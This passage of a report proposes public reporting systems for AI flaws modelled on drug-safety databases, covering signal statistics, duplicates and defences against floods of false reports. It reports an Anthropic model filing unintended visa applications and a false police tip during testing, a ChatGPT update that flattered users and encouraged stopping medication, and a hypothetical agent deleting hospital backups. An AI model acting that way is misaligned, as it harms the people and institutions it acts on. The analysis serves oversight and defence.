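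One verified event should be enough to list a flaw, but unsupported claims should not be, however many arrive. Each entry would describe the behaviour, the systems known to have it, the evidence, and when the behaviour was last seen. Coordinators could privately share the prompt that triggers it with developers, who would test their own models and look for signs of the same attack.

Developers' logs would be the fastest source, but they don't cover open models that people run on their own computers. An independent coordinator should maintain the list, since developers have little reason to add their own flaws.

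Such a list would still be incomplete, as CISA's was for OpenEMR, so reviewers should use it only to move reports up. When a new entry appears, software can search the waiting reports, including those in class 4, for the same behaviour and return any matches to a reviewer.

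## Finding patterns in reports that cannot be checked one by one

Some reports can never be verified. A nurse may remember a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, but if nobody saved the conversation, the developer has nothing to replay. Drug regulators have this problem with most of their reports, since they can rarely give a patient the same medicine again to see whether the reaction returns. So they look for a *signal*, a drug and a reaction that appear together in reports unusually often. A signal is a reason to investigate the drug, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

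### The main databases and who reports to them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports on drugs in FAERS, its Adverse Event Reporting System. Reports on vaccines go to VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA manages with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The EU's database is EudraVigilance. VigiBase combines reports from national agencies around the world, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs it for the World Health Organization.

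The figures below come from Lakhan's *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), and Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues' *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

| Database | Reports held | Received in 2025 | Who sends them |
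|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS | 32.8 million | 2.1 million so far | Health professionals and manufacturers 49%, consumers 48% |
| EudraVigilance | 31.3 million, about 17.9 million cases | 1.8 million | Companies 86%, national authorities 14% |
| VigiBase | 44 million | Not given | Organisations in 160 countries |

Only about 6% of the reports EudraVigilance received in 2025 came directly from patients and consumers, but many of the reports that companies send began with a doctor or patient. VAERS accepts reports from anyone (KFF, *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty*, 2025).

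Storing reports on this scale is cheap. Until March 2026, the FDA handled about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates in seven databases, which cost $37 million a year to operate, or about $6 per report. That doesn't include the cost of specialists to interpret the reports, but specialists don't have to study every one. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 820 came from screening EudraVigilance, or one for every 2,200 reports received that year, and most of the others came from scientific journals.

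The agency closed 74% of the 1,201 signals without further action, and nobody knows how many of those were real. It sent 33 to its safety committee, which received another 27 from EU countries. By the end of the year, 26 of these 60 had led to new product information, including a warning that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow.

Regulators gained little from asking drug companies to look for signals as well. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent 61 separate notices in a European pilot scheme. Regulators judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has dropped the requirement to send them.

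### Finding duplicates without deleting real cases

One case can enter a database several times. A doctor and a patient may both report it, or several companies may find it in the same medical journal. Software that looks for identical entries misses many of these duplicates, because the same symptom might be entered as "rash" in one report and "hives" in another.

VigiBase uses a program called vigiMatch, which scores pairs of reports and flags those with a high enough total as suspected duplicates. Sharing a rare drug raises the score more than sharing paracetamol, because a match on a rare drug is less likely to be a coincidence. Differences lower the score, but a different reaction lowers it less than a different drug, since people describe reactions less consistently. Missing details don't affect the score.

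Barrett and colleagues developed a new version that measures how rare a drug or reaction is within each country and finds dates in the free text. It also scores drug and vaccine reports separately. To measure accuracy, a doctor examined 100 pairs flagged by each method. The researchers also tested the methods on duplicates that regulators had already identified.

| | Old method, drugs | New method, drugs | New method, vaccines |
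|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, depending on the test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

Even the new method was wrong about nearly half of the pairs of drug reports it flagged, so automatically removing one report from each pair would discard many genuine cases. In one African country with 19,042 reports, removing the old method's suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30%. The doctor checked 15 of the pairs the old method flagged and found no duplicates. The new method would have removed only 286 reports, but just six of the 15 pairs checked from its results were duplicates.

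The old method failed there partly because it judged rarity by worldwide figures. Mass treatment and vaccination campaigns also produce many similar reports because they give the same product to similar people at about the same time.

AI updates would create the same difficulty. If 300 people report on one afternoon that a chatbot has started praising dangerous ideas, their reports may look almost identical but describe 300 separate conversations. An engineer fixing the problem needs one entry, while an analyst looking for patterns needs to know that there were 300. The database should merge two reports only if they describe the same conversation or event, and should link other similar reports as possible examples of the same flaw. Session identifiers would make true duplicates much easier for AI developers to recognize than they are for drug regulators.

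### Scoring how complete a report is

A report can meet the four requirements for validity and still lack most of what an analyst needs. In FAERS, 38.5% of reports omit the patient's age and 12.4% omit the patient's sex.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre scores reports for completeness with a tool called vigiGrade. Each report starts with a score of 1, and the tool lowers the score by a percentage for each missing item, with larger reductions for more important items. For example, if a missing start date for the reaction halves the score and a missing age reduces it by 30%, a report that lacks both gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

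Analysts can use such scores to decide which reports behind a signal to read first. They shouldn't use them to reject reports, because the completeness of a report doesn't establish whether it is true. In an AI database, the score should give more weight to details that the developer can check, such as the session identifier and model version, than to a long description.

### The proportional reporting ratio

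Analysts need a way to tell whether a drug's reports mention a reaction unusually often. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the share of the drug's reports that name the reaction with the share for all other drugs. In this example, a database holds 100,000 reports:

| | Name the reaction | Do not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 98,800 | 99,000 |

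If the drug had no connection with the reaction, its share should be about the same as everyone else's. The ratio is therefore

(*a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*c*/(*c* + *d*)) = (20/1,000) / (200/99,000) ≈ 9.9.

If this drug's reports named the reaction as often as other drugs' reports do, about two in 1,000 would name it, but 20 do. A common rule of thumb flags a pair if the ratio of actual to expected reports is at least 2, at least three reports name the reaction, and a statistical test suggests that the excess isn't just chance.

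A high ratio can't show that the drug caused the reaction. Patients who take a heart drug already have heart trouble, so their doctors will report more heart attacks than the doctors of patients with hay fever.

The ratio can't show the risk to each user either, because it doesn't account for how many people took the drug. The 20 reports above would be two per 1,000 users if 10,000 people took the drug and two per million if 10 million did, but the ratio would be 9.9 in both cases. Most reactions go unreported, so even these figures could be far below the true risk.

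### Two ways to manipulate the ratio

Someone can try to hide the signal by sending irrelevant reports about the drug, such as 2,000 complaints of mild headaches, or try to make the drug look dangerous by sending false reports of the reaction.

| Change to the database | Reports on the drug | Reports naming the reaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 2,000 irrelevant reports | 3,000 | 20 | 3.3 |
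| 30 false reports of the reaction | 1,030 | 50 | 24 |

The first attack is much harder to complete. The ratio is still above 2 after 2,000 irrelevant reports, and it would take about 3,950 to lower it to 2. Creating a false signal takes very few reports. If a harmless drug has 1,000 reports and two of them name the reaction, its ratio is about 1. Four false reports would raise it to almost 3 and satisfy all three parts of the rule of thumb.

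Regulators can reduce this weakness by treating small numbers more cautiously. Wiseman, a critic of US vaccine monitoring, told a Senate committee that the CDC was supposed to apply the plain ratio to Covid vaccine reports in VAERS, while the FDA would use an "empirical Bayesian" method. Such methods pull a ratio towards 1 when it is based on few reports. A crude version adds five to both the observed and the expected number of reports. The false signal, with six reports observed and about two expected, falls from 3 to about 1.6. The real one, with 20 observed and about two expected, falls to about 3.6 and still stands out. However, a real new reaction with only six reports would also be missed until more people reported it.

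Even without meaning to deceive, a company that reports every trivial event for fear of a fine lowers the ratio for serious ones. Analysts can detect this by tracking the number of reports that mention the reaction as well as the ratio, because that number stays at 20 however many headaches the company reports.

Reviewers can detect false reports by checking a random sample. If 30 of the 50 reports naming a reaction are false, a sample of ten will contain six false ones on average, and almost certainly at least one. Checking ten takes a fifth of the time needed to check all 50. This works best where a reviewer can look up the event, as an AI developer often can in its logs. Organised floods of reports from many accounts need further defences.

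### Publicity, lawsuits, copies and masking

Ratios can also change because of how people report. If news coverage prompts doctors to report another 20 genuine cases of the reaction in the example, the ratio rises from 9.9 to 19.4, although the drug is as safe as before. Twenty undetected duplicates would have the same effect.

During the Covid vaccination campaign, the US government advertised VAERS with each dose and encouraged people to report problems. Respectful Insolence's *The BMJ publishes another biased investigation that promotes antivax narratives* (2023), a blog post that defends the vaccines, acknowledges that reports overwhelmed the system early on. It's hard to say how many of those reports the advertising prompted, because the campaign was also the largest in the history of VAERS.

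Lakhan lists media attention and litigation among the reasons people report some events more than others. Zantac, a heartburn drug, left the US market in 2020 over a possible cancer risk and then drew tens of thousands of lawsuits. FAERS contains 356,186 reports that name it, compared with 289,723 for metformin, one of the most widely used diabetes drugs. The lawsuits probably explain part of Zantac's total, but Lakhan doesn't estimate how much. The comparison is rough because it counts exact product names, and many reports may use a different name for the same drug.

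*Masking* occurs when a large number of reports about one product hides a signal for another. Suppose a database has 40,000 reports on each of two similar vaccines and 20,000 on everything else. A reaction appears in 1% of the reports on each vaccine and 0.2% of the rest, a ratio of 5. But the ordinary calculation for one vaccine includes the other in the comparison group, which raises the group's share to 0.73% and lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Analysts would ignore a ratio that low, but they can recover the signal by leaving the other vaccine out of the comparison.

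Covid vaccines made this a practical problem. Barrett and colleagues removed reports about them from a January 2023 copy of VigiBase, which reduced it from about 36 million reports to 28.8 million. Only 1.8 million of the remaining reports concerned vaccines, so Covid vaccines must have accounted for about four-fifths of all vaccine reports.

Masking caused one of the FDA's methods to miss myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, as a side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines. Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccinologist at the University of Auckland, explained to Tribe (2026), in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, that reports on these two vaccines dominated the data the FDA compared each of them against. Other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems still identified myocarditis during 2021, and it is now an established but rare side effect of both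 vaccines.

A Senate subcommittee led by Republican Ron Johnson has accused officials of ignoring an FDA scientist who used a method that accounted for masking. Lucas (2026) reports in *Senate Report* that the method flagged "dozens" of signals. Signals have to be investigated, and many turn out to be false, so the number doesn't show how many harms officials missed. But if officials did discourage scientists from trying other methods, as the medical journal *The BMJ* has also claimed, they removed an inexpensive check on the method they were using.

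### A real danger and a misreading

In 2025, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assessed reports that elderly people had needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. The assessment relied heavily on EudraVigilance data and led the European Commission to start a formal review of the vaccine. Clinical trials often miss such problems because they are too small to reveal rare reactions and may exclude vulnerable patients.

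People can also overstate what this kind of data shows. In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, told his staff that Covid vaccines had killed at least ten American children. He based this on 96 child deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*. CBS News reported that his memo didn't give the children's ages, their existing illnesses or the method for linking their deaths to the vaccine. Twelve former FDA commissioners criticised the memo's claims.

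BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* explains that the 73-page review by the FDA's scientists, which later became public as part of a letter, did not definitively link any child's death to vaccination. The review shows that Prasad had stated as fact something the evidence could not establish, though it doesn't prove that no child died from vaccination.

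American children had received more than 138 million doses, according to Inside Medicine, so the 96 reports amount to about 0.7 reported deaths per million doses. Some children will die of unrelated causes soon after any vaccination. To learn whether the vaccine caused additional deaths, researchers would have to compare vaccinated children with similar unvaccinated ones. VAERS doesn't contain the data for that comparison, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) points out.

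### Treating models as drugs and failures as reactions

The same calculation works for AI, with a model in place of the drug and a type of failure in place of the reaction. If 20 of 1,000 reports on one model describe dangerous medical advice, compared with 200 of 99,000 on all other models, the ratio is again 9.9 and someone should investigate.

That investigation would be much easier than in medicine. A developer can ask the model 1,000 questions about doses, do the same with an older version, and compare the errors within a day, without waiting for more people to be harmed. An AI developer can therefore follow up weaker signals than a drug regulator can.

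Developers also know how often people use their models, so they can calculate the rate of reports as well as the number. For example, one version of a chatbot might receive 30 reports of dangerous doses in 500,000 medical conversations, and its successor 40 reports in 2 million. The rate would then have fallen from 60 to 20 reports per million conversations, even though the number of reports rose. Anthropic already has a system called Clio that groups conversations with its Claude models by topic, and similar software could count the medical ones. Regulators could ask for these totals without seeing anyone's conversations.

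Even this rate measures reports rather than failures. If the developer had moved the report button to a hidden menu, making users a third as likely to report, the rate would have fallen from 60 to 20 with no improvement in the model. Developers should therefore record changes to the reporting process alongside changes to the model.

Three differences between models and drugs make the ratio less useful for AI:

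- **Models change quickly.** A tablet has the same ingredients for years, but a developer may replace a model within weeks. If a failure makes up 2% of a version's reports, it takes about 150 reports to produce the usual minimum of three. A version that receives 50 reports before it is replaced will probably never show a signal. Analysts can combine related versions, but they may then hide a fault that only one of them has.
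- **Models share many failures.** If invented citations make up 10% of the reports on every model, every model's ratio is 1. The ratio is good at finding a model that is unusually bad, and useless for a fault that all models share equally. To measure those faults, analysts need rates of use or direct tests.
- **Failure categories aren't standard.** Drug databases use common dictionaries for medicines and reactions. Longpre and colleagues found that AI reporting systems use different categories of flaws and harms, which makes their data hard to combine. If reviewers divide eight reports of one fault equally among "hallucination", "medical advice", "overconfidence" and "other", no category reaches three.

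A short, shared list of failure types would help with the last problem, as long as each report could have more than one type. Databases should also keep the reporter's original words, so that analysts can reclassify old reports when they discover a new kind of failure. Language models could do most of the classifying, and a person could check a sample.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

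The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories about AI from around the world, may not suit this method. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that both are too broad to show how a particular system behaves. The entries are mostly separate news events, often cases of misuse, and can involve any kind of AI, so analysts can do little more than count them by type and severity.

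One entry, for example, describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. It records a serious problem with how the police used the software, but not how often the software misidentifies people.

Journalists also decide which events enter such collections. When a lawyer cites an invented case, a judge may criticise it in a public ruling that reporters can find, whereas a patient who follows bad AI advice at home probably leaves no public record. A ratio based on these entries would partly reflect what journalists consider newsworthy. A rising total could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that newspapers are more interested in it.

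The collections are still useful for finding kinds of harm that reporting forms didn't list. Regulators can also compare the collections with the mandatory reports they have received and ask companies about any events missing from those reports. Both tasks depend on individual entries, so the collections don't need to be representative.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system closer to VAERS, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. It has three parts:

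1. People affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
3. If the reports reveal certain patterns, the administrator takes action, such as returning to an older version.

The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers knew of no widely used public system of this kind for AI.

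An informal example of finding a pattern in such reports came in April 2025, after OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of it agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicine. One strange answer would have proved little, but so many people posted similar ones that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The problem was easy to notice because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives developing delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts did not lead to as quick a response, although the problem was also harder to fix.

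A formal system could find patterns that don't spread on social media. In one of the researchers' examples, applicants report that a bank's loan software has treated them unfairly. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 25% of the reports, its members are three times as likely to report as everyone else. The software may be treating them worse, or they may be more willing to complain. The analyst has to assume a limit on how much more willing they are. If they are at most twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, they must experience the problem at least 1.5 times as often as others.

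Looking at smaller groups can also reveal a danger sooner. The researchers note that the risk of myocarditis after Covid vaccination was concentrated in younger men, and argue that VAERS could have confirmed this earlier if analysts had separated the reports by age and sex.

However, an analyst who looks at enough groups, models and failures will find patterns that arise only by chance. If the analyst tests 50 model versions for 100 types of failure with a 5% false alarm rate, about 250 of the 5,000 combinations will look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. Even testing a single combination on new reports every week gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The loan example uses a sequential test, which lets the analyst keep checking as reports arrive while limiting the total chance of a false alarm, but may need more reports to detect a real problem.

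Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people might try to manipulate the results, as they do by flooding a product's page with bad reviews. Other people may not know that they can report, or may find it too much trouble. A developer that runs the system can keep embarrassing results to itself, while an outside group may run out of money and can't change the model. The paper cites Mozilla, which collected data from YouTube users and found that YouTube's recommendations often led to videos they regretted watching, especially in languages other than English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

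Sharing the work between developers and an outside body would avoid some of these problems. The outside body could collect the reports and publish the patterns, while developers supplied usage figures and tested each suspected fault. They should agree in advance on what would trigger a test, so that developers can't raise the standard after seeing the patterns.

Such a system could save reviewers a lot of time. Reading 10,000 reports at 45 minutes each would take 7,500 hours. If software found 20 signals and reviewers read a random 25 reports from each, they would need 375 hours. They would not read the other 9,500 reports, so they would miss any genuine warning too rare to form a pattern.

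The administrator therefore can't hold a severe report until similar ones arrive. If someone reports that an AI agent has deleted a hospital's backups, a person should read that report immediately, even if it is the only one. The administrator can let reports of minor errors accumulate, including the class 4 reports that a busy team would otherwise record and never read.

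## Handling deliberately obstructive submissions

Someone who wants to obstruct a channel is harder to deal with than a careless sender, because they can adapt to each new defence. A single burst of false reports can also delay reviews for months. Suppose a team can review 100 reports a week and normally receives 80, and someone sends 400 false ones in an afternoon. If the team works in order of arrival, a report sent the next day waits four weeks. The backlog takes 20 weeks to clear, because the team has time for only 20 extra reports a week.

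Nobody seems to have publicly documented a deliberate flood of an AI flaw or incident channel, though an operator might not recognise one because its reports could look just like careless ones. The flood at curl appears to have come mostly from people who wanted money or credit, or who trusted their tools. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other channels that accept public submissions.

### Who might flood a channel, and why

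| Sender | Possible aim | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company | Waste a competitor's time or make its model look dangerous | Many plausible reports about one model |
| A campaign | Make public concern look larger or smaller than it is | Similar reports under many names |
| A state | Keep a vulnerability open while its hackers use it | A short, well-funded flood during the attack |
| A company hiding its own failure | Bury other people's reports about it | Trivial reports about its own product or everyone else's |
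| A person with a grievance | Punish the recipient or force a response | Repeated reports, perhaps under their real name |

Some obstructive senders can do harm without flooding a channel. A few false reports can distort a database's statistics, and a company with a legal duty to report can bury a serious event in a bulk filing. Companies, campaigns and individuals have all misused other public channels. Obstruction by a state is more speculative, but a state could achieve its purpose with a flood that delayed one report by a few days.

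### Submissions that nobody intended

AI agents can also send false submissions that nobody intended. For example, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, the department said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

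The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from another Anthropic test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the company had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page collected tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. When Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

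The screening was right in this case, but the police did not say what had shown that the tip was fake. If it was the vague wording and the missing name, the same screening might discard a genuine tip from a frightened witness.

Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing, but recipients can't rely on every developer to do this. An agent that repeats its mistake on every run could send thousands of forms. A channel could ask automated senders to label their submissions, which would help with software that follows such requests but not with an agent that hasn't detected that it is on the wrong page.

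### The fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the New York attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake.

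| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment, on its campaign to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing, to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards. The lead generators instead invented the comments and signed them with real people's names, without permission. They copied names and addresses they already had, and one used information from a data breach (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The student, by contrast, used fake names and automated software. The attorney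 general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the lead generators' fraud.

Asking commenters for a name and address did not stop the scheme. Schneier on Security (2021) observes that investigators detected it because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

The campaign's method would be less useful against an AI flaw channel. Regulators may take a large number of comments as a sign of public support, but a developer who can reproduce a flaw needs only one good report of it. Recipients can make floods less attractive by not treating the number of reports as a vote, but they would still have to deal with the volume. Spending ten seconds on each of 22 million comments would take 61,000 hours, or about a year's work for 30 people.

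### False copyright notices

False copyright notices are a common way to attack a rival. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for what its users post by promptly removing material after a valid notice. It doesn't have to verify the claim first, so a false notice can get a competitor's page removed. In 2023, Google sued two people it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google said they were trying to remove rival T-shirt sellers from its search results.

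The Act lets victims sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement, but it is hard to prove that they knew it was false. In the best-known case, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music over a notice against her home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. An appeals court held that Universal had to consider whether the video was lawful, but that the company would be protected if it honestly, even unreasonably, believed the video was unlawful. The case began in 2007 and settled more than ten years later.

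These notices are worth faking because the website acts before anyone has checked them. If 50 unverified reports were enough to put a public warning on an AI model, a rival could get one put there with very little effort. A report should therefore prompt a check, and any action against a product should be based only on the result.

### Suspending bad senders and favouring good ones

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces, requires online platforms to stop processing notices about illegal content from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn the sender first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. Before suspending anyone, it must consider how many unfounded notices they sent, what share of their notices this was, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what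 they intended.

Considering the share of a sender's notices that are unfounded protects people who submit many valid ones. Someone with 40 unfounded notices out of 4,000 has a much better record than someone with 40 out of 45. However, as with curl's bans, a suspended sender can often return with a new account.

Under Article 22, platforms must handle notices from "trusted flaggers" first but still have to verify them, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). National regulators appoint organisations that have expertise in finding illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively (*Trusted flaggers*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán). Agence Europe reports that there are more than 70 trusted flaggers. Regulators can suspend or revoke the status of flaggers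 who abuse it.

CCIA Europe (2024), a technology industry group, wants to limit the number of trusted flaggers so that giving their notices priority remains useful. Platforms would benefit from having fewer notices to rush, but the argument is sound, because priority handling works only if most reports don't receive it.

Neither article covers reports of AI flaws. Developers and regulators could still copy both by suspending persistent offenders after a warning and reading reports from proven organisations first. A trusted organisation can make mistakes or lose control of its account, so its status should affect only how soon someone reads its reports.

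### When a large number of complaints is an abuse

EU data protection law lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and complain to a national authority, free of charge, if they get no answer. The authority may refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them. In February 2020, a man known as F R complained to Austria's authority that a company had not replied within a month. The authority refused to act, saying he had sent 77 similar complaints about different organisations in about 20 months and regularly telephoned with additional facts and requests.

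The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (C-416/23, 2025) that complaints are not excessive just because there are many of them. The data protection authority must also show abusive intention, meaning that the person complained for some purpose other than protecting their data rights. The Court pointed out that someone could file many complaints simply because many organisations had refused their requests.

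It also said that governments must give authorities enough resources to handle the complaints they receive. An authority therefore can't refuse a complaint on the grounds that one person is taking up time that others need. But if someone complains about many organisations they have no connection with, this and the content of the complaints may together show that they intend to paralyse the authority. The authority can then either charge a fee or refuse the complaints, but it must give reasons and its choice must be proportionate.

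Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside six lower-court decisions, including the one on F R, because the lower court had not investigated the complainants' motives. Schoenherr's *Austria* (2025) reports that the Supreme Administrative Court also said an abusive intention need not be malicious. In a separate case in March 2026, the EU Court ruled that even a person's first request can be abusive. A man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data less than two weeks later, and sought at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician cited reports that he routinely did this to companies. DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the organisation must still prove the abusive intention, which is difficult.

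So a person may legitimately file 77 complaints, and even a single complaint may be abusive. These rulings concern data protection and don't directly govern AI reporting, but the Court's objection to volume limits applies to both. A researcher who finds the same flaw in 77 products has 77 genuine reports to send. A rule that discards everything after a sender's tenth report would lose 67 of them. Moving the later reports behind other people's in the queue would only delay them, and the recipient wouldn't have to judge the sender's motives.

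The Austrian court's signs of abuse would be a poor guide for judging AI flaw reports. One sign is that a person gets an organisation to process their data only so that they can assert their rights. A researcher who provokes a chatbot into failing just so that they can report the failure is doing something similar, and this is how people find flaws. Another sign is a desire for publicity, which many good researchers have.

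Proving intention is also too slow to stop a flood of submissions. F R's complaint was still in the courts almost five years after he made it. The visa applications had no abusive intention behind them. Recipients need defences that work within hours, whatever the reason for the flood.

### Comparing five defences

The table shows how many false identities someone would need to send the 400 false reports from the earlier example within a week, if the recipient used only one defence.

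| Defence | False identities needed | Cost to a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 1, until the recipient bans it | High, because a record links them to the report |
| Limit of two reports a week per sender | 200, but free email addresses may do | Low, unless the recipient also checks identities |
| Computing puzzle for each report | 1 | Low, mainly a delay |
| Grouping similar texts | 1, if the reports make 400 different claims | Low, but a true report may end up in a false group |
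| Penalty for knowing falsehood | 1, if nobody can trace it | High if an employer can use it as a threat |

**Identity checks and sender limits** work best together. One verified person can send 400 reports if there is no limit, and a limit does little if one person can use 200 email accounts. With both, an attacker needs 200 identities that pass the check to use 200 accounts. If the check is a code sent to a phone and renting a number costs $5, that comes to $1,000, which might deter a person with a grievance but not a company or a state. Checking identity documents would raise the price, but it would also deter more honest people. An employee reporting their own company has to worry that the recipient will leak their name or have to give it to a court. If the recipient is the employer, the check alone may keep them silent.

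**Computing puzzles** make the sender's computer do a calculation that takes minutes but can be checked in an instant. They don't reveal who the sender is. But 400 five-minute puzzles take only about 33 hours of computing, which costs less than $2 at five cents an hour. Raising the cost to $1 per report would require 20-hour puzzles, and few people would wait that long. Puzzles are more useful against enormous floods of submissions. At the same price, the student's 7.7 million comments would have cost about $32,000. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, has software that lets websites require puzzles only during heavy load.

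**Grouping** similar reports lets reviewers read only a few from each group. Software can recognise rewordings of the same claim if it compares the model, the steps and the alleged failure as well as the text. Grouping doesn't reduce reviewers' work when someone submits 400 unrelated claims, even if they all come from one account. An attacker can also exploit grouping to hide a true report by sending 199 imitations with an important step changed. Reviewers who read ten of the 200 at random would have a 5% chance of seeing the true one. Automatically running each different set of steps would greatly reduce this risk for flaws that a rerun can reproduce.

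Penalties only work when the authorities can find the sender, and they come late. Three of the lead generators behind the net neutrality comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three others agreed to pay a total of $615,000 two years later (Insurance Journal, 2023). These settlements come to about 59 cents for each of the campaign's 8.5 million fake comments, not much more than the 49 cents the campaign had spent on each. The attorney general never identified who sent another 1.6 million. Penalties can also frighten honest people, since an employer could accuse a whistleblower of lying. Penalties should therefore apply only to statements the sender knew were false, and the accuser should have to prove that the sender knew.

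Deposits and reputation scores can also discourage false reports, but both are hard on strangers and on people who need to stay anonymous.

### Keeping an anonymous route beside a verified one

Requiring everyone to verify their identity would exclude some of the people with the most important information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give their staff an anonymous internal way to report, and the EU AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous whistleblowers in November 2025. A better arrangement is to offer both identity-verified and anonymous reporting, and guarantee each a share of the reviewers' time.

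Suppose 65 of the 80 ordinary reports each week come through the verified route, where people confirm their identity with a phone number or by other means and can send up to two reports a week. The other 15 are anonymous. The team can read 100 reports a week. It reserves time for 80 verified reports and 20 anonymous ones, and either route can use time the other doesn't need. An attacker now sends 400 false reports through the anonymous route. The table shows how many ordinary reports the team would read that week if it chose at random within each queue.

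| Arrangement | Verified reports read, of 65 | Anonymous reports read, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 14 | 3 |
| Separate routes | 65 | 1 |
| Separate routes, with anonymous reports filtered | 65 | 9 |

Separating the routes protects everyone who can identify themselves but leaves anonymous reporters slightly worse off. Adding a filter that removes 90% of the false reports and 10% of the ordinary ones makes a large difference, as the last row shows. Such a filter could combine grouping with a puzzle that appears only during a flood of submissions.

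The anonymous route should work as follows:

1. The reporter receives a random case number and a private mailbox for reviewers' questions.
2. Software runs any steps the report contains. If they reproduce the flaw, the report joins the verified queue, because a successful test is better evidence than a name.
3. Reviewers choose from the remaining reports at random. If they took them in order, a report that arrived after the flood would wait more than 11 weeks.
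4. The team keeps the reports it has not read or has filtered out.

Many insiders can't supply steps to reproduce a problem, because they are reporting something that happened inside a company. They could report through an intermediary, such as a lawyer or a whistleblowing charity, which checks who they are and forwards the report without their name. The recipient would prioritize the intermediary's reports like those of a trusted flagger, and stop doing so if many were false. The whistleblower has to trust only the intermediary, but the intermediary may also become overloaded.

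*Blind signatures* allow a similar check without revealing who sent which report. The whistleblower's device generates a random number and disguises it. An organisation that has checked the whistleblower's identity signs the disguised number, and the device then removes the disguise without damaging the signature. The whistleblower attaches the signed number to a report as a token. The channel can check that the signature is valid and the token is unused, but neither the channel nor the organisation can link the token to a person. If each person gets three tokens a month, an attacker needs 134 checked identities to send 400 reports in a month.

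Tokens don't hide who requested them. If only two employees of an AI company requested tokens in the month before a leak, both would come under suspicion. A professional body could avoid this by giving tokens to all its members automatically.

A wealthy attacker might obtain 200 verified identities and flood the verified route instead. Reviewers would read only about 12 of the 65 ordinary verified reports that week, but the time reserved for anonymous reports would let them read all 15 of those. The team could tell verified senders about the delay and let those with urgent evidence join the queue for severe reports.

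## Checking that genuine warnings get through

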